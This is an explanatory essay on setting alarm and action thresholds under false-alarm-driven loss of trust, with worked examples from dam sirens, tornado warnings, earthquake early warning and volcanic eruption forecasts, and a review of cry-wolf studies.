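# Choosing alarm and action thresholds for autonomous systems when false alarms reduce trust

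## Basic ideas about alarms, errors and trust

An alarm threshold is the estimated probability, or the score, above which an automated system warns people or acts. Smoke detectors, tornado warnings, hospital monitors and cars with automatic braking all have one, whether or not anyone chose it carefully. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, meaning warnings or actions with no event behind them, while raising it produces more missed events. False alarms can also make later warnings less useful, because people may learn to ignore the system or switch it off.

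Carnation, a city of about 2,200 people in Washington State, had this experience with its dam-failure sirens. The city is 14 river miles below the South Fork Tolt Dam, which Seattle owns. If the dam failed, the flood would arrive in a little over an hour and a half. For decades Seattle tested the sirens every Wednesday at noon, and residents learned that a siren at any other time meant they should leave. On Tuesday, July 28, 2020, at about 11:15 a.m., the sirens broadcast an order to evacuate. Cars jammed the few roads out of town. Some people drove across yards, and others abandoned their vehicles and climbed to higher ground on foot.

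The Tolt dam's warning sirens sounded for 38 minutes although the dam was fine, and the operators' controls had no effect on them. Metal shavings from a hole drilled in a control panel during maintenance had probably shorted out a backup controller, according to the City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025).

More false alarms followed. The reviewers listed over 15 incidents up to March 2024, though some were brief glitches or cases where residents had actually heard a Girl Scout camp's siren. The City of Carnation (2025) counts eight system failures. In the Snoqualmie Valley Record's *A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible* (2025), Mayor Jim Ribail recalled going to the town's evacuation hill during three of the false alarms, "and no one showed up." Resident Collienne Becker told the magazine Nautilus that next time she would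 wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. In March 2024 the dam's federal regulator wrote that the frequent tests and false alarms had made the siren "detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety." Seattle disconnected the speakers that April and, according to Seattle Public Utilities (2025), reconnected them in October 2025.

These accounts are recollections, and nobody counted how many people stayed home. Some residents did begin to evacuate in March 2024, when a contractor accidentally set off the weekly test two hours early. Ana Cortez, the city manager, told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that people either ignore an unreliable alarm or get very nervous. In July 2025 the town's government was still pressing Seattle for a siren that worked. People elsewhere in the state also still respond to false alarms. When tsunami sirens sounded by mistake on the Washington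 coast on November 29, 2026, so many residents of Ocean Shores headed for higher ground that traffic backed up, according to KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026).

The residents' doubts look reasonable given how unlikely the dam was to fail. Engineers put the chance of failure at about 1 in 10,000 a year, while there were eight false alarms in under four years, or roughly two a year. If that rate had continued, the chance that any particular alarm was real would have been about 1 in 20,000.

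A higher threshold would not have prevented these false alarms, however. The reviewers traced them to water, short circuits, computer problems and human error, and found that the equipment for detecting a dam failure had performed well. Requiring stronger evidence of a failure before sounding the siren would only have delayed a real warning. Carnation therefore illustrates lost trust but not a badly set threshold, which is a separate problem and needs a different fix.

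### The four outcomes

Whenever a system judges a case, one of four things happens. A warning followed by the event is a hit. An event without a warning is a miss, or missed event. A warning without the event is a false alarm, and when there is neither a warning nor an event the result is a correct silence. The American meteorologist John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, which CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* sets out as a worked example, fill all four boxes:

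| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

When events are rare, overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of an alarm, because most of the score comes from the times the alarm is correctly silent. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but as a critic pointed out, forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

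"False alarm" here describes an outcome and doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a flood and no flood comes, the forecast may still have been right. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, compares this with fire insurance, which nobody regards as a mistake because the house didn't burn down. She notes that the public distinguishes less clearly between false alarms and near misses, and may count either as the other. This matters because people lose trust over the false alarms they think they have had, which may differ from those counted in official statistics.

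### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Suppose the system scores each case by the weight of evidence that it is dangerous. Dangerous cases score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold will leave some harmless cases above it or some dangerous cases below it.

The standard simple model, which Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, apply to American forecasters, treats both groups as bell curves of equal width. Measure scores in standard deviations above the harmless average, and write $d'$ for the distance between the two averages and $t$ for the threshold. Then

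$$\text{hit rate} = 1-\Phi(t-d'), \qquad \text{false positive rate} = 1-\Phi(t),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The hit rate is the share of events that get a warning, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that get one. Here is what the formulas give for a mediocre detector ($d'=1$) and a better one ($d'=2$):

| Threshold $t$ | False positive rate | Hit rate, $d'=1$ | Hit rate, $d'=2$ |
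|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

A detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its hit rate against its false positive rate for every possible threshold. Raising the threshold moves the system down the curve, which reduces both false alarms and hits. Reducing false alarms and misses together requires a better detector, which has a higher curve. In the table, the better detector at a threshold of 1.5 has the same 69% hit rate as the mediocre one at 0.5, but a false positive rate of 7% instead of 31%.

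American tornado warnings have changed in both discrimination and threshold. The share of tornadoes with a warning in advance rose from about a quarter in 1986 to about 70% in the early 2000s. Brooks and Correia attribute some of the rise to better discrimination, most likely from the new radars of the early 1990s, and some to a lower threshold later in that decade. After 2011 the share fell to about 50%. The false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, also fell, while discrimination stayed about the same. A higher threshold would produce this pattern.

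They connect the change with calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. They infer this from the statistics, and part of the drop came from forecasters cutting the default length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes around the same time. But the inference is fairly convincing, because severe thunderstorm warnings, which faced no such pressure, barely changed in 2012. According to the model, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point from around its level at the time would also lower the detection rate by about two points.

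### Two measures with nearly the same name

The false alarm ratio and the false positive rate both have false alarms on top of the fraction. They differ underneath:

$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all warnings}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all harmless cases}}.$$

Finley's 72 false alarms gave him a false alarm ratio of 72% (72 out of 100) and a false positive rate of 2.6% (72 out of 2,752).

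Meteorologists often call the false positive rate the "false alarm rate," as EUMeTrain's training material *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* does. This term is easily confused with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, but the figure was the false alarm ratio, meaning that about three in four warnings had no tornado. In their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), they also reported that of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

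Weather services have a practical reason to prefer the false alarm ratio. Calculating the false positive rate requires a count of every occasion on which a forecaster considered a warning and rightly decided against it, and as Glahn (2005) points out, nobody has that count for tornado warnings. Brooks and Correia had to assume that one in ten considered cases involved a tornado before they could draw their ROC curve.

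The false positive rate and the false alarm ratio differ most when the base rate, the frequency of the event among all cases the system sees, is low. For example, if an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, then 100,000 cases include 100 events and 99,900 harmless cases. A detector that catches 95% of events and has a false positive rate of 5% gives 95 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones. Its false alarm ratio is 4,995 out of 5,090, or about 98%.

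That detector is quite sensitive. Its $d'$ in the bell-curve model is about 3.3, far higher than in either column of the table above. Raising its threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1% cuts the false alarms from 4,995 to about 100. But the hit rate drops from 95% to about 58%, and the false alarm ratio is still 63%. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the general point that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

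A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a 5% false positive rate while the customer finds that 49 warnings in 50 are false. The customer's number is the natural one to look at when considering trust, since people notice the warnings they get and rarely count the times when no warning came. The frequency of warnings also matters, because a system whose warnings are 98% false could give one false alarm a decade or fifty a day.

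### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance is following a warning, and reliance is carrying on without checking while the system is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). A Carnation resident complies with the siren by heading uphill when it sounds, and relies on it by sleeping through a rainstorm because it is quiet.

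In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make a warning weaker evidence of danger, and missed events should reduce reliance because they make silence weaker evidence of safety. If these were the only effects, a designer could choose the threshold according to which kind of trust, compliance or reliance, the system needed more.

Errors in one type of cue can change how people respond to another. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment in which 60 students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether the target was there. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted a student's readiness to report a target, compared with trials without cues. Making the green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones. But when the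 red cues were right only 75% of the time instead of 95%, the students stopped relying on the green cues too, although those were still right 90% of the time.

So false alarms may damage both kinds of trust. But this was a small laboratory task in which half the images contained a target and a mistake carried a ten-point penalty. The system with more false alarms was also the poorer detector overall ($d'$ of 1.93 against 3.03), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of moving a threshold.

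### Warning a person and acting alone

A warning system helps only if somebody responds, so its benefit depends on the hit rate multiplied by compliance. A system that acts by itself, such as automatic braking in a car, needs no response at that moment. Its false alarms cause harm directly, and people who lose trust in it override it, disable it or decline to buy it.

Real systems can both alert an operator and act on their own. At the Tolt Dam, an instrument reading above a preset threshold sounds an alarm in Seattle's control center, and an operator then checks the dam by camera. Under certain pre-programmed conditions, however, the computer could sound the town's sirens itself if the operator had not completed that check within 20 minutes. Reviewers for the City of Seattle suggested that, if the sirens stayed, a person should make every decision to sound them. This would protect against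 a faulty computer but make the warnings depend more on the operator.

Keeping a person in the loop can reduce accuracy. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students who saw both the image and the cue did worse than if they had simply obeyed the cue, because they gave it too little weight. With the better cues, their $d'$ reached 2.39 in the final block, compared with 3.03 for the cue alone.

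If everyone always responded to alarms, the best threshold would depend only on the cost of protective action relative to the loss it would prevent. Lost trust is a possible reason to set it higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a siren detects 95% of floods but only 40% of residents comply. It then protects 38% of the people it is meant to protect. If a higher threshold cut detection to 80% but raised compliance to 60%, it would protect 48%. If compliance rose only to 45%, the higher threshold would protect 36%, fewer than before.

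The choice of threshold therefore depends on how strongly past false alarms affect people's responses, and researchers disagree about that. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in compliance caused by earlier false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz reported evidence for it from laboratory experiments in the 1980s, while Barnes and colleagues questioned whether it holds for the public's response to weather warnings. Designers have to decide how much, if at all, to raise the threshold to account for an expected loss of trust.

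## The best threshold when everyone responds

To decide how far lost trust should move a threshold, a designer first needs to know the best threshold when trust is not an issue. This section therefore assumes that everyone follows every warning, however many false alarms came before.

### The cost-loss rule

Take a road agency deciding whether to grit the roads tonight. Gritting costs $C$ whatever the weather does. If the agency leaves the roads alone and ice forms, accidents and delays cost $L$. With a probability $p$ of ice, leaving the roads alone costs $pL$ on average, so gritting is cheaper when $C < pL$, or

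$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives this derivation for weather forecasts and traces the underlying model to Anders Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings. The fraction C/L is called the cost-loss ratio. If it is above 1, protection costs more than the damage, so no probability justifies protecting.

Cost-loss ratios in real businesses tend to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.125 for winter road gritting, 0.01 to 0.12 for fuel loading on aircraft, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.03 for drying raisins. A road agency with a ratio of 0.125 should send the trucks out once the chance of ice passes 1 in 8. On nights at that threshold, seven trips in eight will be unnecessary, and the agency still breaks even.

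The rule also limits the false alarm ratio. If the probabilities are right, every warning has at least a C/L chance of being correct, so in the long run the false alarm ratio can't exceed 1 − C/L. For the road agency, the limit is 87.5%. A higher ratio would mean the threshold is too low or the probabilities are wrong.

The best threshold minimizes average cost over many decisions. Richardson points out that someone who could not easily absorb the loss might reasonably act at a lower probability, accepting a slightly higher average cost to avoid a disaster.

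Protective action often prevents only part of the loss. If it prevents a fraction $e$, acting costs $C$ plus the damage that still gets through, $(1-e)pL$. Comparing this with $pL$ gives

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

An action that costs a tenth of the potential loss is worth taking once the probability of that loss reaches 0.1 if the action prevents all the damage, or 0.2 if it prevents half. If it prevents less than a tenth, it is never worth taking.

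Many of the people who leave in an evacuation would have survived anyway, so Woo (2008), writing about volcanoes, states the criterion for evacuating as the proportion of evacuees whose lives the call would save. The resulting threshold can still be very low. A study of the volcanic field under Auckland, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, drew its evacuation zones with a threshold of 0.00826, or about 1 in 120.

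### How strong the evidence must be

A detector measures evidence, and the same evidence means different things for common and rare events. Bayes' rule makes the connection. The odds of an event after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is when the event is coming than when it isn't. A probability above C/L is the same thing as odds above $C/(L-C)$. So if $\pi$ is the base rate, the system should act when

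$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C}{L-C}.$$

The first factor reflects how rare the event is, and the second compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm wastes $C$. A missed event costs $L$, but acting would have cost $C$, so the mistake adds $L-C$.

For a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 999 × 1/9 = 111, so the evidence must be 111 times as probable before an event as at other times to justify acting. The detector discussed earlier catches 95% of events with a false positive rate of 5%, so at that setting its alarms are only 19 times as probable before an event. Suppose each action costs $1 and each unprevented event costs $10. In 100,000 cases, the detector triggers 5,090 actions and misses 5 events, which costs $5,140 in total, compared with $1,000 for ignoring the detector.

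The detector itself is fine, and only its threshold is wrong. In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio at a score $t$ is $\exp(d't - d'^2/2)$, so a required ratio $K$ corresponds to a threshold of

$$t = \frac{d'}{2}+\frac{\ln K}{d'}.$$

With $K = 111$ and this detector's $d'$ of 3.29, the threshold is about 3.08. The false positive rate falls to 0.1% and the cost to about $579, even though the detector now misses 42 events instead of 5. With perfect foresight the cost would have been $100, so the detector achieves 47% of the possible saving.

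The best threshold is quite different for people with other cost-loss ratios. The following figures are for the same detector and the same 100,000 cases, 100 of which contain an event:

| C/L | Likelihood ratio needed | Events caught | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 999 | 32 | 9 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 111 | 58 | 105 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 83 | 944 | 92% |

So a false alarm ratio of 92% can be best even before considering trust. But it would be far too high for someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. If they had to act on every warning in the bottom row, they would pay about five times what they would lose by ignoring the detector.

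Richardson found the same problem in real forecasts of rain five days ahead. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with cost-loss ratios around 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could choose their own threshold, though delivering warnings as probabilities raises other difficulties.

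### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Comparing $p$ with C/L makes sense only if $p$ is calibrated, meaning, for example, that events follow 10% of the forecasts that give a 10% chance. If events follow only 2% of those forecasts, someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acts on them spends five times as much as they save.

Richardson corrects the forecasts by relabeling them to match past results, so the old "10%" becomes 2%. People can then treat the number as the actual probability, but the detector is no better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones.

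Calibration can also become outdated, even if the detector doesn't change. If the detector above moved to a place where the event was ten times as common, a user with a ratio of 0.1 would need a likelihood ratio of only 11 instead of 111. The right probability threshold would still be 0.1, but it would correspond to a lower raw score, so the old threshold on the raw score would be too strict.

### Earthquake warnings

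Earthquake early warning systems use an earthquake's first waves to estimate its size and location, predict the shaking elsewhere and send a warning before the shaking arrives. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked how accurate such a system could be if it had the final size and extent of the rupture the moment the rupture began. No real system has this information, but even with it, the shaking at a given spot would typically differ from the prediction by a factor of about two.

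They simulated the consequences with two kinds of earthquake catalogue. One covered 480,000 years of Californian earthquakes, about 40 million ruptures of magnitude 4 to 8, as felt in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. The other contained 10 million randomly scattered earthquakes. For each earthquake they calculated the expected shaking, drew an "actual" value from the spread around it, and checked whether the decision to warn had been right. The proportions of right and wrong decisions were much the same in all four cities and in the random catalogue.

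In one example, a user suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of *g*, the acceleration of gravity, and gets a warning when the expected shaking exceeds that level. Excluding cases where the system correctly gave no warning, 63% of the outcomes in the random catalogue were missed events, 25% were correct warnings and the rest were false alarms. This omniscient system therefore missed 72% of the damaging earthquakes.

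This happens because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Each step down in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times as common but only halves the shaking. Whatever the threshold is, a great many earthquakes have expected shaking just below it, and some of them shake harder than expected. Those few outnumber all the warnings, because only 0.051% of the simulated earthquakes had expected shaking above 20% of *g*.

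Warning at the damage level sounds like the neutral choice, but it amounts to acting at a probability of 0.5, which is right only for someone whose cost-loss ratio is 0.5. To compare other thresholds, Minson and colleagues calculated the share of earthquake costs that a user would save:

$$\text{saving} = \frac{1-(f+1)\,C/L}{m+1},$$

where $f$ is the number of false alarms per correct warning and $m$ the number of missed events per correct warning. One of their examples is a printer who can pay $200 in lost work to stop the presses and avoid $1,000 in damage, a ratio of 0.2. Even a perfect system would save this printer only 80%, since stopping the presses costs $200 every time. Applying the formula to their results for the 20% level gives roughly the following:

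| Act when chance of damage exceeds | Expected shaking (% of *g*) | Damaging earthquakes caught | False alarm ratio | Saving, C/L = 0.01 | Saving, C/L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48.6 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The lowest threshold in the table is easily the best for a user with cheap protection, even though nearly four in five of its warnings are false. The cost-loss rule gives an even lower threshold, 0.01. The printer should act at 0.2, and lowering its threshold to 0.05 removes almost all of the benefit.

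Minson and colleagues also expect that even users with little tolerance for false alarms will do best with a threshold well below the damage level, because missed events would otherwise dominate. This doesn't follow from their formula in general. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.7 should act only when damage is at least 70% likely, which means waiting for expected shaking above the damage level. That user will miss most damaging earthquakes, but acting costs 70% as much as the damage does.

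Their advice holds for most of the public, since getting under a desk takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious injury. But they doubt that earthquake warnings are a good tool for nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. Real systems will also do worse than the simulated one. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, an error of half a magnitude unit either way can put the predicted shaking anywhere from under 4% of *g* to over 10%.

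### Eruption forecasts

The simulated earthquakes came with known probabilities, but volcano forecasters have a handful of eruptions and a computer model's score. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, took machine-learning forecasts for five volcanoes and worked out what people would have saved by acting on them. Their measure, potential economic value (PEV), is

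$$\text{PEV} = 1-\frac{Cb+Lm}{L},$$

where $b$ is the number of false alarms, $m$ the fraction of eruptions missed, $C$ the cost of a false alarm and $L$ the loss if nobody ever acts. A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than never acting, and a negative score means it is worse.

PEV differs slightly from Richardson's measure for weather forecasts, which compares a forecast with the cheaper of always acting and never acting. PEV compares every forecast with never acting. It also counts no cost for a closure if an eruption follows, which changes the break-even probability from $C/L$ to $C/(C+L)$. Neither difference matters much for volcanoes, where eruptions are rare and $C$ is small compared with $L$.

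Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, is the simplest example. The researchers assumed that closing the summit trails and ropeways costs $1 million a day and that missing such an eruption costs $400 million. With a threshold of 0.80, the model would have caught the eruption but raised 40 false alarms. These would have cost $40 million, a saving of 90% compared with missing the eruption.

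On those assumptions, the closures would pay for themselves even with 399 false alarms per eruption. But this result depends on a single eruption. If the model's score had stayed below 0.80 before that eruption, unnecessary closures would have added $40 million to the $400 million loss.

One test used five eruptions at Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand where an eruption killed 22 people in December 2019. The assumed costs were half a million dollars for each day of closure (in New Zealand dollars in one passage and US dollars in another) and US$20 million for a missed eruption, which allows for eruptions that hurt nobody. PEV was highest at a threshold of 0.89. False alarms used up the savings at low thresholds, and missed eruptions did so above about 0.9.

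The researchers also tried a more cautious threshold of 0.6, which produced more false alarms but still cut total costs by 36% compared with never acting.

The estimated saving at the best threshold is about $220 million, which is hard to reconcile with the stated costs. Five missed eruptions at $20 million each would cost $100 million, so even a perfect forecast could not save more than that. The calculation presumably used larger losses. The general conclusion that missed eruptions dominate is more credible than the dollar figure, because PEV stayed positive across a wide range of assumed costs.

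### A score is not a probability

According to the cost-loss rule, Whakaari should close when the chance of an eruption passes 2.5%, which is half a million dollars divided by 20 million. The best threshold of 0.89 is on a different scale, so it doesn't conflict with this figure.

*Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the Whakaari model. Its score is the share of 100 decision trees (simple branching classifiers) that predict an eruption within 48 hours. Because quiet periods vastly outnumber eruptions, the researchers discarded many of the quiet periods before training each tree, which made eruptions far more common in the training data than in reality. In testing, a threshold of 0.8 produced 58 alerts over nine years, only five of which contained an eruption,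 so an alert at that threshold meant about a 9% chance of an eruption rather than 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.93 cut the alerts to 26 and raised the chance to 15%.

The likelihood-ratio formula shows roughly how a high score can correspond to a low probability. If a model were trained on equal numbers of eruptive and quiet periods and calibrated for that artificial mixture, a score of 0.89 would mean a likelihood ratio of about 8. Whakaari had seven eruptions in those nine years, a base rate of about 0.4% per 48 hours. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives a real probability of about 3%. This is close to 2.5% partly by luck, because votes from decision trees needn't be calibrated even for the mixture they were trained on.

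Ardid and colleagues give more direct evidence by comparing three forecasting methods at Whakaari. The best threshold was 0.89 for a model trained on that volcano, 0.62 for a model trained on several volcanoes, and 94 for a measure of how strongly the ground was shaking. The cost of closing the island was the same for all three, so C/L can't explain the differences.

An agency can identify the best threshold only in hindsight, so the paper suggests starting at about 0.65 to 0.70, where PEV stays positive under many cost assumptions. That seems sensible for the models it tested, but a score of 0.65 from another model could correspond to almost any probability of eruption. An agency could convert the score to a calibrated probability and compare that with its own costs, although five eruptions are very few to calibrate with.

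The cost of an alert must also cover its full length. The 2020 model's 58 alerts lasted nearly five days each on average, so each cost far more than one day's closure. With the costs that Ardid and colleagues assumed, closing the island for all 58 would have cost about $140 million and prevented $100 million in losses from five eruptions. Closing it for the 26 alerts at the higher threshold would have cost about $41 million and prevented $80 million in losses, so the higher threshold is better even though it misses one more eruption.

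All of these savings depend on people complying. Ardid and colleagues say so, and their model even assumes that a closure removes all danger to life. If half of Ontake's hikers had ignored the closures, the fraction $e$ would have been 0.5 and the saving would have dropped from 90% to 40%. Forty false alarms in about two years might well cause that kind of disobedience, and compliance would then depend on the threshold.

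## What false alarms do to the public's response to hazard warnings

Weather forecasters have worried about the cry-wolf effect for decades. According to *False alarms and close calls*, the US National Weather Service aimed to cut its false alarm ratio for tornado warnings from 0.76 in 2003 to 0.70 in 2010. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, states that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at triggering protective action over time. Yet most early studies of real hazards found no cry-wolf effect, and the later ones disagree.

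The effect of false alarms on the public's response is hard to measure, partly because no weather service will deliberately send some towns more false tornado warnings than others, as a laboratory can do with volunteers. Researchers instead compare places that already have different false alarm ratios, or interview people after a false alarm. But the places also differ in other ways, and people don't always report accurately what they did.

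### Casualties in places with more false alarms

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter studied deaths and injuries from tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

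A second casualty study points the same way, although its purpose was to put a value on weather radars. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, analyzed nearly 28,000 American tornadoes from 1998 to 2017, with more than 15,000 deaths and injuries. They fitted the equation

$$\ln \mu = \alpha \ln P + \beta \ln S + \gamma M + \delta F + \varepsilon W + k,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected number of casualties, $P$ the population in the tornado's path, $S$ a measure of its energy, $M$ the share of those people living in mobile homes, and $F$ the local false alarm ratio. $W$ is 1 if the tornado had a warning and 0 if it didn't.

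Their estimate of $\delta$ was 0.579, so a ratio 10 percentage points higher meant about 6% more casualties (95% confidence interval: 3% to 9%). By the same estimate, reaching the NWS's 2010 goal would have reduced casualties by about 3%. Issuing a warning reduced expected casualties by 55%, a much larger effect.

Both studies infer from casualties, not from direct observation, that people ignored warnings, and Cho and Kurdzo's equation gives only weak support for that inference. If people were ignoring warnings because of past false alarms, the false alarm ratio should affect casualties in tornadoes that had a warning but not in those without one. The equation can't show this difference, because $F$ raises expected casualties by the same proportion in both cases.

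The timing of the false alarms is also a problem. Cho and Kurdzo calculated each place's false alarm ratio over two long periods, one before and one after October 2007, when the NWS stopped warning whole counties and began drawing warning areas around storms. The ratio for a tornado in 2009 therefore includes false alarms from 2015, which could not have affected how people responded. As a result, the equation partly measures the kind of place where false alarms are common, and such places may be dangerous for other reasons. For example, the researchers note that casualty rates and false alarm ratios both vary with the time of day, but they left time of day out because their radar model did not need it. They also found that false alarm ratios rise with distance from the nearest radar. People far from a radar may live further from a hospital, and the equation doesn't include distance to a hospital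 either.

Even if false alarms do weaken the public's response, that doesn't necessarily mean forecasters should issue fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service (NWS) could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, because the two effects on casualties were about equal.

Cho and Kurdzo's figures are less favorable to a higher threshold. Brooks and Correia estimate that lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point also lowers the detection rate by about two. The lower ratio would prevent roughly 0.6% of casualties, while the missing warnings would add 1.5% to 2%. This probably exaggerates the harm, since the tornadoes that forecasters miss tend to be weak. Only 67% of tornadoes in the weakest class had a warning, compared with at least 95% in the three strongest. After allowing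 for that, the casualties prevented and added could be about equal, as Simmons and Sutter thought.

### What people did after a warning

Interviews can measure behavior more directly than casualty counts can. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned random landline numbers after 17 severe-weather events in different areas between 2008 and 2010. In 804 interviews, all completed within a month of the event, they asked whether people had done anything to protect themselves, their family or their property. They then compared the answers with the county's average false alarm ratio over three years.

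People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to act. A ten-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of taking any action by 18%, which would, for example, reduce the share of people acting from 50% to 45%. Compared with doing nothing, the odds of taking shelter fell by 39%, and the odds of looking for more information or protecting property fell by 24%. The regressions controlled for age, sex, race, children, family emergency plans, trust in local weather providers and the number of tornadoes in the county.

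Trainor and colleagues described this as the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behavior, and urged significant caution in interpreting it. That caution is justified because the response rate was 11%, two-thirds of respondents were women, and 31% were over 65. The published fit statistics also imply that the main regression used only about 370 of the 804 interviews, presumably because the others had missing answers.

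A bigger problem is that everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio. The study therefore has at most 17 different ratios to compare, but an ordinary regression treats every household as independent evidence. The true margin of error is probably much wider than the published one.

The events also varied widely. Riley County, Kansas, had a tornado in the second-strongest class, Tulsa and Denver had false alarms, and the Bronx had a tornado that the NWS missed. People have more reason to shelter in some of these events than in others, but the regression didn't include the strength of the event. The three-year average also covered the year of the event, so a false alarm could raise a county's ratio while also giving its residents little reason to act.

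A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. The researchers ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. They asked whether people had taken action after an alert about a past tornado, such as going to a safe place at home or collecting supplies, and matched the answers to the false alarm ratio in each person's county over the previous five years.

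They analyzed the surveys in two pairs. In both pairs, people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were slightly more likely to have acted, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For each 10-point increase in the ratio, the combined 95% interval runs from 2% lower odds of acting to 11% higher. The interval for Trainor and colleagues' result is 6% to 29% lower. These intervals don't overlap, so the two studies conflict if their published margins of error are right.

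The null result also has weaknesses. The average false alarm ratio in these counties was about 87%, and around 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm. A typical county had only about 13 warnings in five years, so one tornado more or less would move its ratio by about eight points, and this much noise tends to hide a real effect. Respondents also had to recall a past tornado, which some may have remembered poorly, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about one from the previous few weeks.

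I think Trainor and colleagues' estimate is probably too large and the southeastern estimate too close to zero, but this would be hard to prove or disprove.

People give mixed answers when asked directly about the cry-wolf effect. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings and 38% that they would second-guess them. When giving reasons for not acting in the past, 1,341 people said they hadn't thought the storm was a threat, 868 cited a previous experience, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. The previous experience could equally have been a false alarm or a tornado that missed them.

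### Actual and perceived false alarm ratios

False alarms can presumably make people stop responding only if people notice them, and people seem to notice surprisingly few. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, although most of the areas had an official false alarm ratio above 50%. Southeastern residents put their local ratio at 39% on average, less than half the real figure.

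People in places with more false alarms don't perceive many more of them. The correlation between actual and perceived false alarm ratios was about 0.01 in the southeastern surveys. Trainor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.075, which disappeared once they controlled for other factors. People who trusted their local weather providers gave lower estimates, so their estimates may reflect general opinions of forecasters as much as any count of false alarms.

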